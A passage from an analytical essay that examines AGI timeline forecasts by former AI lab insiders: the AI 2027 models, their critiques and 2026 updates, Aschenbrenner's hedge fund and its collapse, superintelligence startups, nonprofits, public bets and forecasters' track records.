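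The simpler of their two methods extends the trend in models' time horizons, which METR measures mostly with programming tasks. If a model completes nearly all the five-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and almost none of the day-long ones, its 50% time horizon is one hour. Its 80% time horizon would be shorter, because the model has to succeed more often. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls the straight line on METR's graph "a great place for a forecast to start".

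To turn that line into a date, a forecaster has to choose its starting point, slope and end point. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and its post-2024 figure of 3.5. Jurkovic's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years. The simulation draws each input at random from a range, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this many times to get a median.

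METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. If an automated coder needs a time horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 167-fold from there, which takes about 7.4 doublings. If it needs three work-years, the horizon must double about nine times.

| Time horizon required | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
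|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | end of 2027 |
| Three work-years | early 2029 | spring 2031 | early 2028 |

The right-hand column shows the most disputed assumption in the model. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take less time than the one before, even without AI helping with the research. They argued that people find the step from one-day to two-day tasks harder than that from one-month to two-month tasks. An engineer who can run a month-long project already knows how to plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes, and has little more to learn to run a two-month project. Lifland and Jurkovic conceded that this may not carry over to AI, and that the faster trend since 2024 rested on few data points.

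If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 40 months (four months divided by 0.1), so the time horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. The predicted date for an automated coder therefore can't be later than that, however long the tasks it must be able to do.

### How AI is meant to speed up the later steps

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the point when AI roughly matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of short AI research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic list what such a system would still lack and estimate how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 pace of progress. Lifland's medians were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without automatic feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5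 for anything he had missed. These add up to about 42 months.

Those 42 months of work would take less time because AI would help with the research. With that help, progress might be 1.1 times as fast as in 2024 at the start, and 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder arrives. In the model, the extra speed grows exponentially between these points, from 0.1 to 7.5, so progress is 1.87 times as fast halfway through the remaining work. With these figures, the work takes about 22 months.

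In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in this part of the code. The program had applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier instead of only the extra speed, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point instead of 1.87. This error would cut the time in the example above from 22 months to about 16, and it made the real model's median about nine months earlier.

The forecast depends even more on who estimates the inputs. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch used the same framework and estimated the gaps at about 75 months in total. They thought AI would need 18 months to learn to work without automatic feedback, compared with Jurkovic's estimate of three. Their model's median was 2032, and their overall median was 2033. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* attributes the extra year to the chance that governments intervene, or that labs have setbacks or don't prioritize coding.

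### The critique by titotal and others

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of both methods. It focused mainly on the accelerating curve, which had little supporting data and made the model surprisingly insensitive to the data it did use.

Under Lifland's median settings, the accelerating forecast barely depends on its key measurement, the time horizon of the best AI in March 2025. Going from METR's 15 minutes to ten years of work takes about 16 doublings. That is 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but only 37 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If METR had instead measured one second, which would mean the best AI was 900 times worse, the superhuman coder would arrive 44 months later on the constant trend but only five months later on the accelerating one.

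The published results are consistent with this. Lifland's required horizon was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, yet the time-horizon method gave both a median of 2027. One possible defence is that forecasters would change the other settings if AI could manage only one-second tasks. That is reasonable, but it means their judgement about which settings are sensible matters more than the simulation.

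Lifland and his colleagues accepted several of titotal's points. They agreed that a graph they had shared on Twitter did not show a typical run of their model, and apologised for it. They also dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, which relied on the difference between public models and labs' internal ones. They admitted that they had guessed the highest achievable RE-Bench score, though they preferred this to fitting no curve. They also said that perhaps RE-Bench shouldn't be in the model.

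Other critics objected to the list of gaps. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that this approach has a poor record in AI, because people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires and keep finding new gaps after closing the old ones. One respondent replied that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work, but conceded that people had once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. The critics also considered the assumed growth in compute after 2028 implausible. That assumption affects the long tail of the forecast more than its early years.

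Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025 after earlier feedback. His median for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 with the time-horizon method and from 2028 to 2030 with the other method. His overall forecast was already 2030 in April, because he had allowed for the model being wrong. He had therefore used his judgement to correct for errors that nobody had yet found in the code. This reflects well on him as a forecaster but makes the simulation look less useful. A disclaimer added in December 2025 says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

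### What the time horizon measures

Even if forecasters extrapolated METR's trend perfectly, they would still not know what the time horizon means for real work. To measure a one-year horizon directly, METR would need tasks that take skilled people a year, and it would have to time people doing them. Forecasters therefore have to extend the trend far past the tasks that anyone has timed.

The result also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. If the horizon doubles every four months and the required horizon stays the same, a forecast based on the easy-to-check tasks would put an automated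 coder about 17 months earlier than METR's figures suggest, while one based on the internal tasks would put it four to six months later.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI show that the 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. He suggests that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary work. This objection is serious because it uses data from inside a frontier lab, but Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and a few months is a short time to measure a trend.

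### The rebuilt model and the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

On 31 December 2025, the team replaced both methods with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. It ties AI's abilities to effective compute instead of the calendar, so the later dates move if companies buy fewer chips or AI speeds up research. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team assumed that AI would help less with research before that point.

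The new model also has a more practical milestone, the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. After that, the forecast depends mostly on how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, since a company whose AI writes perfect code can still waste computing power on bad ideas.

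Both men's AGI medians moved later through 2025 and then came forward again.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo said in November 2025 that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland changed his forecast in July after the corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and again in November after early results from the new model.

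The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now assumed that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, and Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That second change, which was a matter of judgement, brings the forecast forward by about six months if horizons double every four months.

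The team also gave a little weight to inside opinion. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* notes that some AI company researchers the team respects still expected automated research sooner than the team did, and were "doubling down, both in public and in private discussions". It adds that many other researchers have longer timelines. Two years after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo had to judge how far to believe what people at the labs told him, much as other well-connected outsiders did.

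By August the team had become less comfortable with time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduces two alternatives. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The other, which the team prefers, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

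An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simplest version of this method tracks the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo thought that the current uplift was 2, that the extra part was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That gives an automated coder around May 2028. (The full model gives an earlier date, since it has AI speeding up the trend.)

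The starting figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, an uplift of 4 brings the date forward to September 2027, and an uplift of 1.2 pushes it back to May 2029.

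Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the settings for all three methods himself. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results.

According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's August forecast had a median of November 2028 for AGI, a 23% chance by the end of 2027, and 2028 as the most likely year. This fits what he told the Senate in September about automated research. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a Turkish account of an interview, reports that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%.

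Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed in August, although they had worked together for over two years with the same data and largely the same model. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland attributed much of their disagreement over automated coding to "a pure vibes-level difference". Progress in coding agents made 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo, while Lifland felt automated coding would take longer. Much of their disagreement about the period after automated coding came from one setting, how fast AI improves at research taste, which Kokotajlo put at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Using Lifland's figure in Kokotajlo's model increases the time between automated coding and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Because even these two disagree, an outsider is unlikely to find the right date by studying the model.

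### Grading the scenario

The team also compares reality with the scenario and adjusts its forecasts accordingly. It estimates how far measures such as benchmark scores, company revenue, spending on data centres and AI's effect on research have moved compared with the scenario, then combines the results into a single pace. A pace of 75% means that changes that take 12 months in the scenario are taking 16 months in reality.

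The first grade averaged about 65%, but the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the measures behind it differed widely. The team estimated that the uplift from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then, while the leading labs' revenue was at 80%. The newsletter argued that the grade mostly reflected measures like benchmarks and construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. The *AI 2027* side replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but a company can sell more of it without getting much closer to automating its own engineers.

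In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Kokotajlo used 75%. The team calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. These dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after publication, because 20 months in the scenario would take 27 months at 75% and 33 at 60%.

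The authors are grading their own work, and they had to make several choices that affect the result. Between the two evaluations, they dropped some predictions whose dates had passed and began to estimate public and internal uplift separately. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping when the scenario began, which made progress on that measure look slower. They have been fairly open about failures, and called the section on China a miss because the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the story describes.

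"AI 2027" made its worst numerical error in predicting the results of a survey on how much the public cares about AI. The team wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed far more prominent to them than a year earlier. In the discussion under the update, a reader objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, so the survey was more trustworthy than their impression. A team member agreed that outsiders who knew nothing else should trust the survey over the team's impressions. But public attention doesn't make AI improve faster, so it is relevant to grading the story but not really its timeline. Leaving the survey out would have raised the estimated pace of progress and brought the forecast forward.

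### The November 2026 update

The team made its most dramatic revision less than three months later. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They calculated that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure.

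In the update, every author now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed development. At roughly that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines on the team, had previously given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

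They reached these figures in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's published figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and the uplift that staff report gave mid-2028. They also looked only at the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

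The last calculation is the weakest of these. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so the runs that survive the filter are rare ones with extreme settings. If METR is right, the model was probably wrong in some way that the authors have not yet identified, and filtering its output does not fix that. The authors call their attempt to explain the error highly preliminary and warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

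The case for moving the forecast also depends almost entirely on one estimate with a wide range. If Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times its historical rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's speed-up would be about 1.24, hardly more than the 1.2 that the authors tried for May, and the case would be much weaker. If the true value were at the top of METR's range, even a forecast of 2027 might be too late.

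TheZvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland wrote that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. TheZvi, who also expects rapid progress, put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the default instead of a possibility. A forecast that shifts by three years after one report could easily shift back after another. Forecasters should respond to strong evidence, but such shifts suggest that readers shouldn't plan around the exact year.

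The report that swayed Kokotajlo came two and a half years after he left OpenAI, from outside evaluators to whom Anthropic had given access. TheZvi complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people should have believed lab staff earlier, since they had been describing this acceleration for months. He has a point, because METR's estimate broadly agrees with what the companies had been saying. But before the report, outsiders had no good way to tell an accurate account from the enthusiasm of people who like their own tools. Even now, Anthropic has redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, which is the part that matters most for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

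## Companies, funds and nonprofits built on the forecasts

Several former researchers have built organisations around their beliefs about AGI. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver founded companies that aim for superintelligence, and Kokotajlo and Miles Brundage run nonprofits. Staking money or a career on a belief is some evidence of sincerity, but it also gives the founder a reason to persuade others. A stake is evidence about a date only if the founder would lose something by getting the date wrong.

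### Aschenbrenner's hedge fund

Aschenbrenner publicised his investment firm on the day his essay came out. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released with the essay, Patel named the anchor investors as Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. The trading firm Jane Street invested later. Reports of the firm's starting capital range from $100 million in Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* to about $225 million in *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site.

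Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, describes the fund's original strategy. It bought shares in companies likely to benefit from AI, such as makers of chips and suppliers of power, and bet that shares in industries AI might hurt would fall. The results were extreme:

| Period | Return after fees |
|---|---|
| 2025 | +193% |
| January to June 2026 | +439% |
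| July to September 2026 | −65% |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% |

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026), $100 invested in the fund at the start of 2026 was worth $539 by the end of June and about $189 by the end of September. The same amount invested at the end of June was worth $35 by the end of September.

Borrowing caused most of the fund's losses. According to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, the fund held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of its own money. At that ratio, a 15% fall in the shares wipes out 60% of the investors' money. When AI stocks fell in July 2026, the fund sold most of its public portfolio to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports that the fund's assets fell from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion,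 mostly private investments. About $5 billion of that was a stake in Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026).

The fund's latest regulatory filing, from 16 November 2026, lists its holdings on 30 September. The largest shareholding was $441 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. The fund also held shares in CleanSpark, IREN and Bitdeer, which have all mined Bitcoin and own sites with large power connections. Another shareholding was in Fermi, which is developing power for data centres. The rest were call options, which pay off if a share price rises above a set level. They covered the computing company Nebius, the memory maker SanDisk, the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and a fund of memory-chip stocks.

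These positions add up to $1.58 billion, but about two thirds of that is the value of the shares underlying the options, and the options themselves cost much less. The filing also leaves out short bets, private stakes and most foreign shares. US rules give funds 45 days after a quarter ends to file (*situational awareness lp*, 2026), so outsiders always see an old portfolio. Every holding on the list had fallen by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026), and nobody outside the fund knew whether it still owned them.

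### Why the returns don't confirm the date

A fund like this can make money from rising AI spending even if AGI never arrives. Suppose it buys shares in a chipmaker that earns $10 billion a year, and investors value the company at 20 times its earnings, or $200 billion. Over the next two years, technology companies double their spending on AI chips and the chipmaker's earnings double. If investors still pay 20 times earnings, the company is worth $400 billion. The fund sells its shares for twice what it paid. Ten years later it turns out that AI models make good assistants but can't do most jobs, and the fund still keeps its profit.

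A fund that invests based on an AGI forecast can lose money even if the forecast is right. Suppose a chipmaker's shares trade at twenty times earnings. If investors become nervous and will pay only ten times earnings, the shares lose half their value even though earnings hold steady. This could happen a year before AGI arrives, and a fund that had borrowed heavily might collapse before it could benefit.

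This happened in July 2026. Nothing that month suggested that AGI had moved further away. The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft reaffirmed their plans for AI spending around the time of the sale. Within about a week, shares in the computing company CoreWeave, one of the fund's former core holdings, had risen 47%.

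Most of the fund's money was also in bets that don't require AGI. At the end of June, the memory makers SanDisk and Micron accounted for $11.3 billion of the $20.2 billion in its regulatory filing, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026). Its short bets on software companies were closer to a test of Aschenbrenner's view, because AI that can write any program might ruin those companies, while an ordinary boom in AI spending need not. Their shares rallied in July as the chip stocks fell, but this is weak evidence against his forecast, since the market could be wrong about software for years.

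In a letter to investors dated 24 November, Aschenbrenner wrote that the fund's structure had failed, not its view of AI. This seems fair, since a crash in memory stocks is weak evidence about when AI will match people. But by the same reasoning, the 439% gain in the first half of the year didn't show that he was right about AGI.

### The 2028 forecast

The letter contains a new forecast of "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026), which relies on press coverage of the letter. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article from the Chinese company Tencent, explains the reasoning. Aschenbrenner thinks AI is already helping to improve algorithms so much that overall progress is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before. His fund's model predicts that 2027 will bring as much progress as two to six years at the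 2024 pace, with a median of about three. From 2028, he expects AI to speed up chip design and data centre construction as well.

Much of his evidence comes from figures about AI use inside the labs. At OpenAI, AI agents now do about eight days of work for each day of human work, up from 0.7 in May 2025, though an agent's day of work may produce less than a person's. He also uses METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, which had just led Kokotajlo's team to bring its own forecast forward. Because the two forecasts share this important source, they aren't independent.

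The letter's revenue forecasts are easier to check. Aschenbrenner expects the leading labs' combined annualized revenue to exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027. For Anthropic alone, he forecasts $1.2 trillion with few restrictions on AI and $420 billion with heavy ones. The higher figure would be about 15 times Anthropic's annualized revenue when the letter came out.

However, even the Anthropic stake depends fairly loosely on when superintelligence arrives. If Anthropic reached only the lower figure, its revenue would still have grown about fivefold in a little over a year, and its shareholders could do very well without superintelligence. They could also do badly if superintelligence did arrive, because competitors might force prices down or a government might take control of the company, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner predicted in his essay.

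### Sincerity and salesmanship

The favourable view of the fund is that Aschenbrenner risked his own money on his beliefs. A spokesperson told Goldman in 2025 that he had almost all of his net worth in it. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described him as putting his money where his mouth is. *jeffreycaruso's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Aschenbrenner as saying when he launched the firm that he would bet on AGI and superintelligence before the end of the decade, and that "if that's wrong, the firm is not going to do that well".

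That is a reasonable answer to the charge that he doesn't believe what he writes. It is less convincing as support for his forecast date, because his firm did very well for 18 months without AGI. A 22-year-old with modest savings also risks much less by investing them in a fund than he stands to gain from managing other people's money.

Critics think the fund gives him a reason to promote short timelines. Axios pointed out in 2024 that as an AI investor he was "not a disinterested party", and some of his former colleagues accused him of raising money off the hype around AGI. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records a remark he made in the podcast that supports their concern: "if AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x". AGI is "priced in" once other investors expect it and have bid up the shares that would benefit. An investor who already owns those shares then profits, whether or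 not AGI arrives.

Aschenbrenner's opinion alone can evidently move the share price of a small company. His fund reported a large stake in SharonAI at the end of September, and he made the case for the company in a letter to investors. A stock analyst posted the letter online, and SharonAI's shares rose by more than 50% after it circulated, according to Hindustan Times. There is no sign that Aschenbrenner arranged the leak, and the fund may have sold its shares by then.

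He is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Respekt's *Označoval se za proroka umělé inteligence. Ve čtyřiadvaceti přišel o miliardy* reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating the July collapse and that nobody has accused him of wrongdoing.

He probably believes his forecast, but he also benefits when others believe it. Even if he is sincere, he may notice evidence for short timelines more readily than evidence against them.

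### Two companies that aim for superintelligence

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, left in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company raised $1 billion that September, according to Reuters, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, according to the Financial Times. It had no product and planned not to sell one until it had built safe superintelligence.

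In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever when he expected an AI that could learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. Sutskever answered five to 20 years, or roughly 2030 to 2045. Hinton, who supervised his doctorate, has often given the same range. Sutskever's forecast is much later than Aschenbrenner's, although Sutskever had led OpenAI's research and co-led the team Aschenbrenner worked on.

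The company's plan fits the early end of this range much better than the late end. If it spent $500 million a year, $3 billion would last six years. If superintelligence took until 2045, the company would have to keep raising billions for two decades without selling anything. The plan suggests that Sutskever takes early dates seriously, but he said in the same interview that the company might release something earlier if timelines turned out to be long.

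Investors could value the company at $32 billion without expecting superintelligence soon. If an investor thinks it has a 4% chance of one day being worth $1 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is $40 billion. The shares would then look like a decent purchase even to an investor who expects the company to fail, at least if the wait isn't too long.

Gross, who later left the company for Meta, had also backed Aschenbrenner's fund. The two ventures rest on different theories. Aschenbrenner's essay relied on the continued growth of computing power, whereas Sutskever said in 2025 that scaling up current methods would no longer be enough and that the field needed new ideas.

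David Silver, who led AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, later founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026, the company announced that it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. It wants to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human text, much as AlphaGo's successors learned Go by playing against themselves.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), an essay by Silver and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argues for this approach but gives no year for superhuman AI. Silver's decision to start a company offers slightly more evidence of his timeline. If language models were going to automate AI research by 2028, a new laboratory with a different method would have about two years to catch up with far richer rivals. Silver presumably thinks either that those rivals will get stuck or that his method can overtake them. If he expects them to get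 stuck, that would be a reason to doubt a date of 2027 or 2028, but starting the company could still be a sensible gamble even if he thought such dates fairly likely.

The two founders answer the charge of self-interest differently. Safe Superintelligence argued in its founding statement that having no products protects its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. It does remove pressure from customers, but investors who have paid billions will eventually want a return. Silver told Wired that he would give any money he makes from his company to charity. Doing so would remove much of the financial motive, but a founder who wants to be first to superintelligence still needs investors to believe it is achievable.

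### Two nonprofits

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project is funded by donations and grants, and nobody there stands to make a fortune if share prices rise. But the people most likely to donate are those who worry that AGI is close, and a forecast of 2060 would attract much less attention. It would also make a month-by-month scenario pointless and leave little to report in a quarterly update. The project therefore depends on short timelines more directly than Aschenbrenner's fund does.

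In the months after *AI 2027* made them famous, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median AGI forecasts to later dates. This is the best evidence that the project's donors haven't dictated its forecasts, because a group that only wanted to alarm its donors would have had no reason to publish the change. But many of these donors admire forecasters who change their minds in public, so the project may have lost little support by doing so.

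Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI until October 2024. That December he wrote that AI would almost certainly surpass people in nearly every cognitive domain within the next few years. In January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of frontier AI companies. Fortune reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, and that some donors were current and former employees of those companies.

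AVERI would still have a purpose if AGI were 30 years away, so its existence is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Companies already make safety claims about their models that outsiders can't verify, just as investors couldn't rely on company accounts without auditors. Brundage is in a hurry because he expects AGI within a few years. That leaves too little time for professional standards and laws to develop slowly, as they did in accounting, so he has to persuade companies to accept audits before any law requires them.

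### Bets on a dated milestone

A bet that a specific event will happen by a specific date avoids most of these problems, because its outcome doesn't depend on chip stocks. At the end of 2024, Brundage made such a bet with Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had criticised Hinton's television interview. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks they listed by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

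Brundage risked ten times as much as Marcus, so he would break even on average only if his chance of winning was about 91% (20,000 out of 22,000). Taking that bet suggests much more confidence than calling 2027 plausible, or even than giving it as a median forecast. He might have accepted slightly bad odds for the publicity or because the money goes to charity, but persuading people that AI is advancing quickly won't help him win.

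The ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of them. Some of the tasks depend on taste, so a panel of judges will decide. The list doesn't quite define AGI, since a system could pass it and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

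Such bets are rare among former insiders, partly because someone who expects AGI to transform the economy may not care much about winning money afterwards. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. For example, the sceptic pays $1,000 today, and the believer pays back $2,000 in 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, the believer gains on average only if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 50%, so accepting these terms implies a median forecast before that date. A former insider could accept such a bet without disclosing anything confidential.

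## Track records and comparison with other forecasters

Brundage and Marcus can't settle their bet until the end of 2027, and most other dates that former insiders have given are at least as far off. The main claims are:

| Speaker | Date said | Event | Probability | Date due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | May 2023 | AI smarter than a human | None given | 2028 to 2043 | Not yet due |
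| Hinton | Early 2024 | AI smarter than people | 50% | 2044 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo | June 2024 | AGI | 50% | End of 2027 | Open |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job | "Strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Open; automation is partial |
| Saunders | September 2024 | AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it | "Plausible" | September 2027 | Open, but looks unlikely |
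| Saunders | September 2024 | AI that could be catastrophically dangerous | At least 10% | About September 2027 | Depends on the threshold |
| Toner, reporting what lab staff believed | September 2024 | AI roughly as smart as a human | None given | 2025 to 2027 for some staff, 2034 to 2044 for many | First year passed, rest open |
| Brundage | End of 2024 | AI that can do eight of ten listed tasks | About 91%, going by the odds | End of 2027 | Open |
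| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AI that matches the best specialists at almost all mental work | 50% | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person, then becomes superhuman | None given | 2030 to 2045 | Not yet due |
| Kokotajlo | September 2026 | Automation of the whole AI research process | About 50% | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner | November 2026 | "Full-on superintelligence" | None given | 2028 | Not yet due |

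These AGI forecasts are still untested, because the only date that has clearly passed is the earliest one Toner relayed, and she never endorsed it. But Kokotajlo and Hinton both made earlier, narrower forecasts that outsiders can check.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 post

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He said he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from the story.

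"What 2026 Looks Like" stayed surprisingly close to events. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) identifies 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect of a story in which each year builds on the last.

Several of the hits were specific:

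- He wrote that by 2023 AI models would earn back their training costs within about a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $2 billion at the end of that year, when training a leading model cost upwards of $100 million.
- He put the largest training run by 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reader of the evaluation pointed to Grok 2, at about 3 × 10²⁵.
- He wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about having them run longer before they answer. OpenAI announced o1, which works this way, in September 2024.
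- He predicted that AI assistants would finally become useful for serious work in 2026.

He was wrong that new factories would relieve the chip shortage in 2024. According to the evaluation, only three of the seven factories that opened between 2022 and 2024 seemed able to make AI chips, and none could make the most advanced ones. He also wrongly expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political territories, including one built by a Christian coalition with its own email and payment systems.

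Kokotajlo expected AI to reach expert level in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other, and thought that training on such games would produce useful agents. Meta's Cicero played the game well in 2022, and companies instead trained their agents on mathematics, programming and web research. He therefore predicted the arrival of agents roughly correctly but was wrong about the training that would produce them.

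The evaluator spent about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo less than two months later. The scores depend on who is judging. The evaluator considered the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 one of the worst in the post, while a reader thought it was completely right.

Kokotajlo reviewed the post himself in an interview with the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He accepted that he had been wrong about chip factories and probably about propaganda. But he rejected the suggestion that he generally expects the physical world to change faster than it does, and pointed out that he had predicted no self-driving cars. This is a fair defence, but the prediction was hardly a success, because Waymo was carrying passengers without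 a driver in several American cities by the time of the interview.

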